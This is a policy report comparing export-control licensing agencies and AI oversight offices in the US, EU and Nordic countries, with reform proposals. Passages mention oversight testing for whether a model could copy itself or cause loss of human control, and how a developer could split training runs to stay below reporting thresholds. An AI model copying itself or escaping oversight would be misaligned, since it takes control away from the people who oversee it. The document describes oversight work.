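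Sweden's Inspectorate of Strategic Products is more clearly separate. It is an independent agency that decides licence applications itself, using information from the Security Service, military intelligence and the signals intelligence agency, according to the Swedish Government's *Strategic Export Controls in 2025* (2026). Fees for its control work pay for much of its budget.

The inspectorate also has an advisory council with members from every party in parliament. The council can discuss a sale before a company signs the contract, and few countries give legislators such early access. The inspectorate reports all its dual-use decisions to the council, but the six cases the council discussed in 2025 all concerned military equipment.

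Although the inspectorate is independent, it has little ability to find diverted chips. It made 50 compliance visits to companies in 2025, but its inspections abroad cover only light weapons. The American bureau's officers abroad, by contrast, can visit data centres. Companies do not report their actual deliveries of dual-use items, so the government doesn't know how many of the licensed goods were exported.

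Norway created its Directorate for Export Control and Sanctions on 1 January 2025. Until then, the Foreign Ministry handled all licensing, according to the State Administration Database. In the 1980s, at the time of the Kongsberg case, the trade ministry was responsible for it.

The Norwegian Government made the change to advise companies and universities better, process applications faster and recruit specialists more easily. Conflicts between promotion and control had little to do with it. The foreign minister is still responsible for export control and makes the policy.

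In November 2024, while the Foreign Ministry still handled licensing, Norway began requiring licences for some emerging technologies. The Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Norwegian exports of defence-related products in 2024* (2025) cites semiconductors as an example of a technology countries want to control and describes a "difficult balancing act between security and trade policy interests". The new directorate will therefore apply a compromise between these interests that its parent ministry has already made.

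### What refusal rates leave out

In 2025 Britain's trade ministry refused 3.6% of applications for standard individual licences, and Sweden's independent inspectorate refused about 2.1% of applications for listed dual-use items. The two rates measure different things (only the British one includes arms, for example), so they don't show which agency is stricter.

A government's refusal rate also depends on which outcomes it counts. Britain refused 508 applications and granted 10,537. Officials decided that another 2,888 needed no licence, and 1,297 more ended because the applicant withdrew or officials stopped the case, often for lack of information.

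| How to count the British applications | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Official method: granted, refused and no licence needed | 3.6% |
| Granted and refused only | 4.6% |
| Granted, refused and withdrawn or stopped, treating the last group as refusals | 14.6% |

The last figure is too high, because some applicants withdrew for harmless reasons, such as having asked for the wrong type of licence. But it is close to the 15% of American applications that BIS did not approve in fiscal 2023, including those it returned without a decision. Comparing the American 15% with the official British 3.6% would greatly exaggerate the difference.

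Sweden also gives companies preliminary rulings before they apply. In 2025 the inspectorate issued 53 such rulings on listed items, and 14 were negative. If it had counted those 14 as refusals, and none of the companies had applied afterwards, Sweden's refusal rate would also be 3.6%.

The goods and destinations differ too. Swedish companies rarely need a licence to send dual-use items elsewhere in the EU, and a general licence covers most sales to ten friendly countries, so most applications are for riskier sales. For China, Sweden granted 188 licences and refused nine applications, or 4.6%. The United States failed to approve about 30% of applications involving China in fiscal 2022. But Sweden granted no licences in the computer category in 2025, and its largest category was equipment for processing materials, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the inspectorate would treat AI chips.

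A refusal rate also gives every application the same weight. A refused application from ASML can be for a machine worth tens of millions of euros, while another company's may be for a single valve.

### What the Peddling Peril Index measures

The broadest comparison of export control systems is *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024), published by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group. It scores 200 countries and territories on 104 indicators, with up to 200 points for laws and 400 for enforcement out of a maximum of 1,300.

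| Place | Who licensed at the time | Total | Laws | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Trade ministry | 1,075 | 198 | 360 |
| Britain | Trade ministry | 1,064 | 198 | 333 |
| Australia | Defence ministry | 1,049 | 198 | 341 |
| Singapore | Customs | 1,041 | 192 | 348 |
| Sweden | Independent agency | 1,027 | 197 | 311 |
| Germany | Economics ministry | 1,026 | 198 | 332 |
| Norway | Foreign ministry | 1,025 | 198 | 296 |
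| Netherlands | Foreign ministry | 1,024 | 199 | 331 |
| Japan | Economy ministry | 1,008 | 191 | 352 |
| South Korea | Trade ministry | 1,004 | 197 | 320 |
| Israel | Economy ministry | 883 | 175 | 226 |
| Malaysia | Trade ministry | 881 | 198 | 305 |
| Taiwan | Economics ministry | 734 | 199 | 174 |
| China | Commerce ministry | 578 | 197 | 58 |

The nine places with a trade or economics ministry in charge average 273 points for enforcement, against 325 for the other five. This gap is weak evidence for moving licensing elsewhere, because it depends almost entirely on China and Taiwan. Without those two, the remaining seven average 318. Albright and colleagues also warn that Taiwan is hard to rank because of its disputed status as a state.

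The index is a weak guide to chip controls. It concentrates on goods for nuclear weapons, relies mostly on public sources and uses information from 2022 and 2023, before most of the known cases of AI chip diversion. Singapore ranked fifth out of 200, but American officials later came to see it as one of the main places where diversion happens. China scored 58 points for enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with how it controlled rare earths in 2025, unless its enforcement depends mostly on what its leaders care about.

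### American pressure on the other governments

Many of these governments tightened their chip controls soon after Washington asked them to or threatened to act itself. The United States secured parallel commitments on chip controls from Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan in January 2023, according to the issue brief *Export Controls Beyond Security*. A trade ministry's strict controls may therefore reflect US pressure rather than its own preference.

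The United States has also rewarded governments that adopt their own controls. When BIS extended its rules on foreign-made chipmaking machines in December 2024, it exempted machines from Japan and the Netherlands but not from Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore or Malaysia. The exemption let the Japanese and Dutch governments make their own licensing decisions, which gave even a trade ministry a reason to want controls.

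Washington has used threats of this kind before. In 2007 the Commerce Department, a trade ministry, pressed other governments to be stricter by drafting a rule that would have put extra restrictions on countries through which sensitive goods often leaked. Albright and colleagues report that it never had to adopt the rule, because the targeted countries created export control systems first.

The Netherlands and Japan faced similar American requests at the same time, so comparing them partly controls for American pressure. The Netherlands left the decision to a minister in its foreign ministry, and Japan left it to its economy ministry. Both governments published their final rules about two months before the rules took effect, avoided naming China and left many older machines uncontrolled. Chinese companies bought heavily in both countries afterwards. In 2024, China provided more than a third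 of ASML's revenue and, in some quarters, nearly half the revenue of Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chipmaking equipment.

The choice of ministry seems to have made little difference there. But the Dutch minister was also responsible for promoting trade, so the two arrangements were more alike than they appear from the ministries' names.

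## Who receives reports on large training runs in the United States and the EU

Export licences do not show what American companies do with the chips they keep at home, so a government has to require reports to find out what those companies are training. The United States nearly set up a permanent reporting system in 2024, which BIS would have run. The European Union has one now, run by a Commission department that also promotes the digital industry.

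### The reporting rule BIS proposed in 2024

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), told the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing the most powerful AI models and from anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from industries that matter to national defence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, remarked that the order used a Cold War defence law but also addressed discrimination and lost jobs.

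BIS started with a compulsory survey, which it issued on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as building such models or planning to. In September the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports from any American company, organisation or person that passed either of two thresholds:

- a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- a computing cluster with fast internal connections and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second

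Models trained mainly on biological sequences had a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, and BIS planned a separate survey for them.

A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at its peak, would reach the training threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs achieve much less than the peak, and at 40% of it the same run would take 29 days. An H100 does about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so the cluster threshold is roughly 100,000 H100s, or 0.5% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world total. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take, at 40% of peak, to reach the American training threshold and the EU's lower one.

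| H100 chips | Days to 10^25 operations (EU) | Days to 10^26 operations (US) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 | 2,894 |
| 10,000 | 29 | 289 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 29 |

BIS needed both thresholds to see who could train a large model as well as who was doing so. A developer with 10,000 H100s could pass 10^26 operations in under ten months and would have to report the run but not the chips, while a cloud company with 150,000 chips that trained nothing would still have to report the chips.

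The rule would have come closer than any earlier federal rule to requiring AI safety reports. Companies would have emailed BIS every quarter with their plans for the next six months. BIS would then have given them 30 days to answer questions about the security of the training process, who held the model weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour. BIS wanted to know, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could copy itself.

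A weakness of the proposal was that BIS might learn of a run only after it had finished. A company with slightly more than 100,000 H100s could decide on 16 April to start a run and finish it in mid-May. Its next report would not be due until 15 July, and its answers to BIS's questions might not arrive until late August. BIS could not have stopped the run anyway, because the proposal gave it only a right to information.

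BIS expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and estimated the total reporting burden at 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one person, so the reporting burden was a poor reason to oppose the rule.

The bureau wanted the reports partly to judge whether "action is necessary to stimulate development" of powerful models. The Defense Production Act explains this promotional aim at least as well as the bureau's position in a trade ministry does, because the Act treats the competitiveness of American industry as part of national defence. The Defense Department would probably have given a similar reason if it had used the same Act.

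### Cloud customers and the change of president

Biden's order also covered people who rent chips. *House Document 118-75*, his message to Congress, describes new duties to keep records and report on foreign users of American cloud services, including those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2024 Commerce proposed a know-your-customer rule that would require American cloud providers to check the identity of foreign customers and make sure their foreign resellers did too. The proposal relied on emergency powers against foreign threats, so it could not cover American customers renting the same chips.

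President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he told officials to review everything the government had done under it, an instruction recorded in the notes to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The reporting proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), seems never to have become a final rule.

The cloud proposal apparently stalled as well, although Trump had ordered the first version in January 2021. The remote-access rule of November 2026 now serves part of the proposal's purpose for data centres abroad.

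Revoking the order removed the instruction to collect reports, but BIS kept its authority to survey companies under the Defense Production Act. That authority came from an older presidential delegation, and BIS had long used it to study other industries. The reports therefore ended more because of Trump's decision than because of the law or the choice of department. If Biden had given the job to the Energy Department, its secretary would have had to stop collecting reports too.

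### The testing centre inside Commerce

Commerce still has an office that examines powerful models, but it is in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement laboratory, rather than in BIS. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it in NIST with similar responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov (2025). By autumn 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

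The centre tests models under voluntary agreements. ExecutiveGov (2026) reported that by May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and that developers often removed safeguards so it could see what the models could do. It cannot make a company hand over a model, report a training run or act on a finding.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the centre's duties both evaluating cyber, biological and chemical risks and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. A presentation by NIST (2026) listed spreading the use of AI through the American economy first among the centre's focus areas. This dual mandate gives the centre some reason to play down bad test results, though there is no public evidence that it has done so.

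Lack of money is a more obvious problem. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the centre's budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives about $15 million, because it counts half of a two-year $10 million loan, and puts British spending at almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80–90 million. At the end of September 2026, NIST (2026) noted that the centre's frontier assessment team was not hiring.

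The centre has also lost two directors. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, according to Derek Johnson of CyberScoop, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

In June the administration told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, asked the White House to lift the ban, arguing that open findings help researchers and that the centre had warned businesses about security flaws through its reports on Chinese models from DeepSeek. ABC News later overstated the ban by writing that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST lists an assessment of a Chinese model released in mid-June and new draft guidance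 open for comment until February 2027. The ban may apply mainly to American models, which a safety regulator would most want to know about.

### The licence order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The company could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

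Two weeks later, Commerce let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a 30 June letter in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

Commerce took an American company's best product off the market worldwide, which a ministry that always put sales first would probably not have done. But Commerce may not have made the decision. Transformer describes a contest for influence among presidential advisers, business leaders and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in which Lutnick seems to have had less influence. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

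The testing centre had apparently examined the model days before it went offline, but this had little effect on the outcome. At a House hearing in July, members asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, whether the bureau had done its own analysis. Kessler said assessment was the centre's job (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that this type of letter, unlike an ordinary licence, did not need review by State, Defense and Energy. The power and the expertise therefore sat in different offices within Commerce, and no outside department had to agree.

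The legal basis is also uncertain. The Harvard Law Review asks whether a company has "exported" anything when its model answers a prompt from abroad. The bureau's 2009 opinion on remote computing makes the broader reading, that it has, look weaker.

Export law is also poorly suited to controlling training. It applies when a model or its technology reaches a foreigner, so a team made up only of Americans could continue a dangerous run. But it could disrupt a developer with many foreign researchers, because those researchers would need licences to keep working on the model.

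### A voluntary scheme run by security agencies

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of a voluntary scheme for testing powerful models and gave Commerce only a consulting role, through NIST. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

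The order rules out using the scheme to create compulsory licences for new models, but this did not stop Commerce from using export law. Kessler told the House that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed out of the scheme, so joining is not entirely voluntary.

The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. These tests measure danger more directly than compute does, but they only work once a model exists. A government that wants advance notice of training still needs a compute threshold, even a crude one, because developers can estimate the number of operations in a planned run.

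Outsiders know little about how the scheme works. The White House finished the framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal work on AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the testing centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear politics will shape the centre's findings, while supporters expect it to get more money and attention.

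### The EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it. The provider can argue that the model does not pose such a risk. Unless that argument succeeds, it must test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

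The office is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy, which also funds supercomputers and supports European AI companies. Some of the office's own staff promote innovation, while others work on safety and compliance. Formally, this is a dual mandate much like Commerce's.

The Commission's legal powers are far stronger than the American testing centre's. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

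DG CONNECT has these powers because legislators wrote them into the Act, so a department that promotes an industry can also have strong powers to regulate it. DG CONNECT may still be reluctant to use them, and four months is too short to tell. Strict regulation also does less economic harm to the EU than it would to the United States, since most of the largest models come from American and Chinese companies. When the rules threatened European developers in late 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties for these models with codes of conduct.

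The AI Act applies to models offered in the EU. It generally does not cover a company that trains a model in Texas and never offers it in the EU, however large the training run.

### State offices in California and New York

California and New York chose offices with no duty to promote AI. Since January 2026, California has required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, so it can learn about unreleased models. From January 2027, New York will require incident reports within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator.

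An emergency office knows how to respond to a disaster but has little experience testing AI. The bank regulator is used to inspecting powerful companies and since 2017 has required them to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, but it will also have to learn about AI. Neither state requires advance notice of a training run, and neither office can stop one.

In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to evaluate state AI laws, as part of a plan to challenge some of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to override one. That makes the state reports harder to abolish than the federal ones, which Trump ended by executive order.

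### What the choice of office changes

Where the office sits within government seems to matter most for staff expertise and secrecy. NIST has attracted technical staff that an enforcement bureau or an emergency office would struggle to hire. Transformer describes the talent at NIST's AI centre as among the strongest in Washington. Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, once led alignment work at OpenAI. Transformer also notes that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. This is weak evidence of poor work, because companies may leave out findings that the government wants to keep private.

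The centre leads unclassified evaluations, while the NSA can compare what a model can do with classified intelligence on foreign hackers. Moving all testing to the NSA would give the testers better intelligence, but other scientists could no longer check most of the results. BIS would not have been much more open, because the Defense Production Act generally bars publishing what companies report.

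An office's power to act depends much more on the law than on where it sits in government. The testing centre would gain no authority over developers by moving to the Energy Department, and the AI Office would keep its powers if the Commission moved it out of DG CONNECT. An office's survival also depends on the law. A bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) would require the Secretary of Commerce to appoint a director for the centre within three months, and Transformer expects that establishing the centre in statute would protect it from a hostile administration.

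| Office | What it receives | Chip holdings | Power to block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS, under the 2024 proposal | Training plans, safety tests, large clusters | Yes, above the cluster threshold | None |
| BIS now | Export licence applications | Mainly exported chips | Foreign access, if export law covers it |
| CAISSI | What companies volunteer | No | None |
| EU AI Office | Notices of large models, serious incidents | No | Yes, in the EU |
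| California's emergency office | Incidents, summaries of internal risks | No | None |
| New York's financial regulator | Incidents, from 2027 | No | None |

Only the 2024 proposal would have given one office information on both training runs and chips. The AI Office can ask how many operations a model's training took and how long it lasted, and could use the answers to estimate the number of chips. For example, a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days implies about 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak performance. But this estimate would cover only the chips used to train that model, not the developer's whole stock or a cloud company's idle chips.

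An American company that buys 200,000 chips and keeps them in the United States apparently has no federal duty to report the chips or the model it trains on them.

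## Proposals to move export controls or create a dedicated compute body

Critics of the Commerce Department have proposed four ways to change who controls American chip exports and who monitors large training runs. Congress could give export controls to the Defense Department, merge them with financial sanctions in a new agency, leave them at Commerce but let other departments force decisions, or set up a separate office for AI. By early December 2026, Congress had done none of these, although it had required Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to report more about its licences.

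### A transfer to the Defense Department

Representative Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Prioritizing National Security in Export Controls Act on 28 October 2022, with Robert Wittman and Greg Steube as co-sponsors. The bill would have moved Commerce's licensing powers to the Defense Technology Security Administration, which already reviews licence applications for the Pentagon (Morgan Lewis, *Congress Considers Legislation to Shift Export Control Jurisdiction*, 2022). According to the bill's text, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had "manifestly been unable to resolve the conflict of interest" between promoting trade and protecting security (quoted in WorldECR, *Commerce ‘inept’ at reconciling security and trade needs*, 2022).

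Some of the bill's evidence was poor. It said the Entity List had only 70 Chinese names, but according to a critique on the legal site JD Supra, Chinese names filled 185 pages of the list at three to five a page, which makes at least 555. Banks had probably counted a separate list of military buyers, which BIS described as incomplete.

The bill also claimed that BIS approved almost every request to export technology to China, while JD Supra put the rate for 2021 at 67.4%. Both claims could be defended, depending on whether the total includes applications returned without a decision. BIS approved 3,990 applications, refused 526 and returned 1,407. Excluding the returned applications raises the approval rate to 88%, close to the "nearly 90%" that Representative Michael McCaul's staff later cited in criticizing the bureau.

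Three weeks before Banks accused BIS of inaction, the bureau had begun today's chip controls by restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Biden White House wanted those rules, so they don't disprove the conflict of interest.

The bill would have given the Pentagon office all of the licensing work but, as JD Supra reads it, only 20% of BIS's budget, or about $47 million based on the 2026 budget. The bill would also have barred Commerce's senior executives from moving with the work, presumably to keep the department's culture out of the Pentagon office. It apparently would not have barred licensing officers, so many of the same people might have handled the same applications, as seems to have happened when Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission.

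An article on JD Supra expected exports to nearly stop during the move, and asked whether Commerce would then become one of the reviewing departments. If it did, Defense would decide and Commerce would have to object or appeal. Officials would probably then have granted licences over security objections less often, and those approvals were the failure Banks had in mind. The change would not have stopped a sale that the president had personally approved, such as that of the H200.

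Congress took no action on the bill after referring it to three committees, according to ProPublica's *Prioritizing National Security in Export Controls Act of 2022*. Steube revived the idea in a 2024 bill, which lapsed when that Congress ended. In 2025 Banks, by then a senator, turned to a different remedy, a bill administered by Commerce that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. The Senate put the measure into its version of the annual defence bill, but the final text left it out.

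More recent proposals for transfers are narrower. A Senate bill from December 2025, listed in Open States' *S 3508*, would move control of certain munitions exports from Commerce to State. It went to the Foreign Relations Committee. A House bill from May 2026 would authorise an export controls office in the State Department, according to AIP's *Strategic Export Controls and Border Security Enhancement Act 2026*. Its name closely resembles that of State's existing programme for helping foreign governments run their own controls, so the bill probably would not take licensing away from Commerce.

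### One agency for export controls and sanctions

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on China, blames the division of work between departments more than Commerce itself. In the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025), it asks Congress to consider a single agency that would combine at least:

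- BIS, from Commerce
- the Office of Foreign Assets Control, which runs financial sanctions, from the Treasury
- the Office of Export Control Cooperation, from State
- the Defense Technology Security Administration, from Defense

The new agency would belong to the intelligence community, so its staff would see reports on smuggling networks as they came in. It would have enforcement powers like those the Treasury uses for sanctions, which include freezing a company's assets and cutting it off from dollar payments. Those measures would hurt a small chip reseller more than a licence requirement it already ignores.

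The agency's head would report to one cabinet official or to the president, "unencumbered by the interagency processes". This would have made it clear whom to blame in the Megaspeed dispute, since Bessent could not have complained that another department was in charge. But the Commission leaves the choice of official to Congress, which could pick the Secretary of Commerce. Howard Lutnick would then have controlled sanctions as well as export licences.

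The design also removes a safeguard, the right of other departments to appeal against a licence. Defense's technology specialists would work for the head of the merged agency, so in any dispute over a licence they would be arguing with their own boss. The head would decide quickly, whether strict or lenient, and nobody outside the agency would have a vote.

The Commission concedes that a merger is "likely a multi-year process" and recommends changes at BIS in the meantime. BIS would require tracking technology on advanced chips, host a unit of intelligence analysts, and pay rewards to whistleblowers. It would also apply a flat policy of denial to license applications that it now only presumes it will deny. In January 2026, BIS instead loosened its licensing policy for the H200 chip.

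Another of the interim recommendations would suit AI safety better than most export rules do. Foreign customers would have to rent the most powerful chips that are still legal to export, through the cloud, instead of buying them. Companies in China could rent too, if the cloud provider checked their identity and reported suspicious use. A provider can cut off a renter's access, which a seller cannot do after selling a chip. BIS chose instead to restrict such rentals through its remote-access rule.

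### The 2026 bills to make Commerce decide

Several 2026 bills would leave licensing at Commerce but make it harder for the department to delay. Representative Ann Wagner's bill, which concerns the Entity List, would let other departments bypass BIS and compel the End-User Review Committee to vote on a company, according to Inside Trade's *House bill would allow agencies to sidestep BIS* (2026). Her office describes a 30-day deadline for proposed changes. The committee already has 30 days to vote, but that period starts only when its chair, a Commerce official, circulates the proposal.

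Of the proposed remedies, this bill most closely matches a known failure, but it would speed up only proposals from State, Defense and Energy, so the Treasury would still have needed one of them to put Megaspeed forward. The bill would also have changed nothing if no department ever made a formal proposal.

McCaul said an earlier version of his and Wagner's bill would give security-minded departments a "fair say in these decisions" (Export Compliance Daily, *House Panel Advances Bills on Gun Export Controls, Entity List*, 2024). The House debated it on 9 September 2024 (Congressional Record, 2024), but it did not become law.

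Representative James Baird's bill deals with late or missing export rules. The Secretary of State, Defense or Energy could propose a rule, and the Export Administration Review Board, which includes all three and the Secretary of Commerce, would have to vote on it by a deadline. If a majority agreed, the secretary who proposed the rule would have to start the rulemaking, according to a summary on Congress.wiki. Had the bill been law, those three departments could have begun to close the remote-access gap without waiting for Commerce. Faster rules could also mean less input from industry and more mistakes, according to the same summary.

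McCaul's bill covers "is-informed" letters, which BIS uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence. Lutnick used one against Anthropic in June 2026 without review by the other departments. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) says the bill would put these letters through interagency review, and so does the office of Senator Kevin Cramer, who introduced the Senate version with Andy Kim.

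The text that McCaul introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026), does less. Its interagency process applies to licences that companies seek because of a letter, but not clearly to the decision to send the letter. A letter would lapse 60 days after BIS issued a licence under it, unless Commerce published the letter or wrote a regulation. If BIS never issued a licence, the letter could apparently stay in force indefinitely. The limit would not have mattered in Anthropic's case, because BIS dropped the requirement after 18 days.

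The bill would also change who advises BIS. Each technical advisory committee would have equal numbers of security experts, industry specialists and academics, so BIS would still get technical advice from companies, but industry could not hold a majority. Each committee would have to meet at least every 120 days and send its minutes to Congress.

Other measures address the shortage of staff. A bill from Representatives Jefferson Shreve and Sydney Kamlager-Dove would strengthen recruitment at BIS, according to *Shreve Introduces Legislation To Protect Critical U.S. Technologies From China* (Office of Representative Jefferson Shreve, 2026). In June Kamlager-Dove also offered an amendment to the defence bill that would require at least 30 export control officers abroad (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*, 2026). BIS had 11 in 2025. They carried out more than 1,400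 end-use checks in fiscal 2024, or about 127 each.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told a House subcommittee that he also wanted 30 officers. The amendment would station them to cover every region, leaving BIS little reason to send trade-promotion staff to inspect buyers, as it did for firearms. A modest amount of money would therefore remove one of the clearest conflicts of interest at Commerce without moving export controls out of the department.

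The amendment's findings also put licence applications in 2024 at more than 45,000. If that is right, applications fell by nearly a third, to about 30,500, in 2025, rather than by the quarter that Bloomberg's sources reported.

| Proposal | Main change | Last known progress |
|---|---|---|
| Wagner's bill | Forced votes on the Entity List | Introduced, spring 2026 |
| Baird's bill | Other departments can start export rules | On a House committee's agenda, April 2026 |
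| McCaul's bill | Limits on letters to single companies | Passed committee 43–1; Senate version introduced |
| Shreve and Kamlager-Dove's bill | Better recruitment at BIS | Introduced, January 2026 |
| Kamlager-Dove's amendment | 30 officers abroad | Offered, June 2026 |

None of these appears to have become law by early December 2026. The annual defence bill was their best remaining chance. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Congress was still considering stricter chip controls for the final text in December. Any bill not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

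The reform that survived is the August 2025 law requiring yearly reports on licences for blacklisted firms. Akin Gump notes that the law also covers end-use checks, but gives Congress no information that it could not already have requested. The law's value depends on whether BIS sends the reports.

### Which office would regulate AI

Export licensing reform does not address the risk of an American company training a dangerous model at home. In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for overseeing such training. Companies that sold or rented out large amounts of computing hardware would have had to report big purchases and vet their customers. Developers would have had to notify an oversight body before starting a training run above 10^26 operations, and get a licence before releasing the resulting model.

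The senators left open who should oversee. They suggested four options: a body to coordinate existing agencies, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, or a new agency. Commerce had NIST and BIS, while Energy had supercomputers and long experience with nuclear secrets. In December 2024 the senators introduced a bill that would have put a new AI safety office in Commerce. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended weeks later.

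Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal called for an independent oversight body in 2023, but their September 2025 bill would place oversight in the Department of Energy. The department would run a compulsory testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, checking for risks including loss of human control. A developer that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to propose a permanent oversight system to Congress within a year.

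Choosing the Department of Energy makes some sense because its national laboratories employ scientists who can handle classified work on weapons. But Energy also promotes AI. It is offering federal land for AI data centres and runs the Genesis Mission, Trump's programme to speed up science with AI. Its predecessor inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's research and development, not its safety work. Energy would be an odd place to put an AI regulator if the reason for avoiding Commerce is Commerce's dual mandate.

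In *AI Action Plan*, a report that the State Department commissioned but did not endorse, the consultancy Gladstone AI proposed a new regulator called the Frontier AI Systems Administration (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024). The report names competition among the leading AI companies as a key driver of catastrophic risk. The regulator would license the training and release of powerful models, and could ban training above a set level of compute. The power to impose such a ban would be much stronger than any power an American office now has, and stronger than anything in the 2024 reporting proposal.

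The campaign group ControlAI would instead turn the government's existing AI testing centre into an independent regulator outside Commerce, covering models above set compute thresholds. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* also proposes building on that centre and giving it a clear mandate for large-scale risks. Both proposals would start with staff who already know how to test models, which is easier than recruiting for a new agency from scratch.

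In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a testing regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The FAA's record with the 737 MAX should worry supporters of such a regime. The paper mainly criticises a rival framework from OpenAI, which spells out how federal law would override state law but largely does not define the measurement methods or the assessors.

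The American Action Forum notes in *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* that Congress had not passed any comprehensive law on AI development. The administration has nonetheless moved towards licensing. LawAI, a legal research group, reports that officials considered a compulsory system like the one for new medicines. The Center for American Progress argues that the voluntary testing scheme and the other steps taken in 2026 already amount to licensing in practice. If so, the government is licensing models without having decided which office should do it.

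### The case for keeping the work at Commerce

The fullest published argument for Commerce comes from researchers who want more regulation of AI. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers help the government oversee their customers. Providers would protect model weights from theft, record who used how much compute, check developers' reports and, if the law allowed it, cut off customers who broke the rules.

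A cloud company could do much of this without reading a customer's code. It already counts chips and hours for billing, and power consumption and traffic between machines can help it tell whether a customer is training a large model. A developer might split a run between companies to keep each part below the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but a run of 10^27 would then need more than ten companies, and few have that much capacity to rent.

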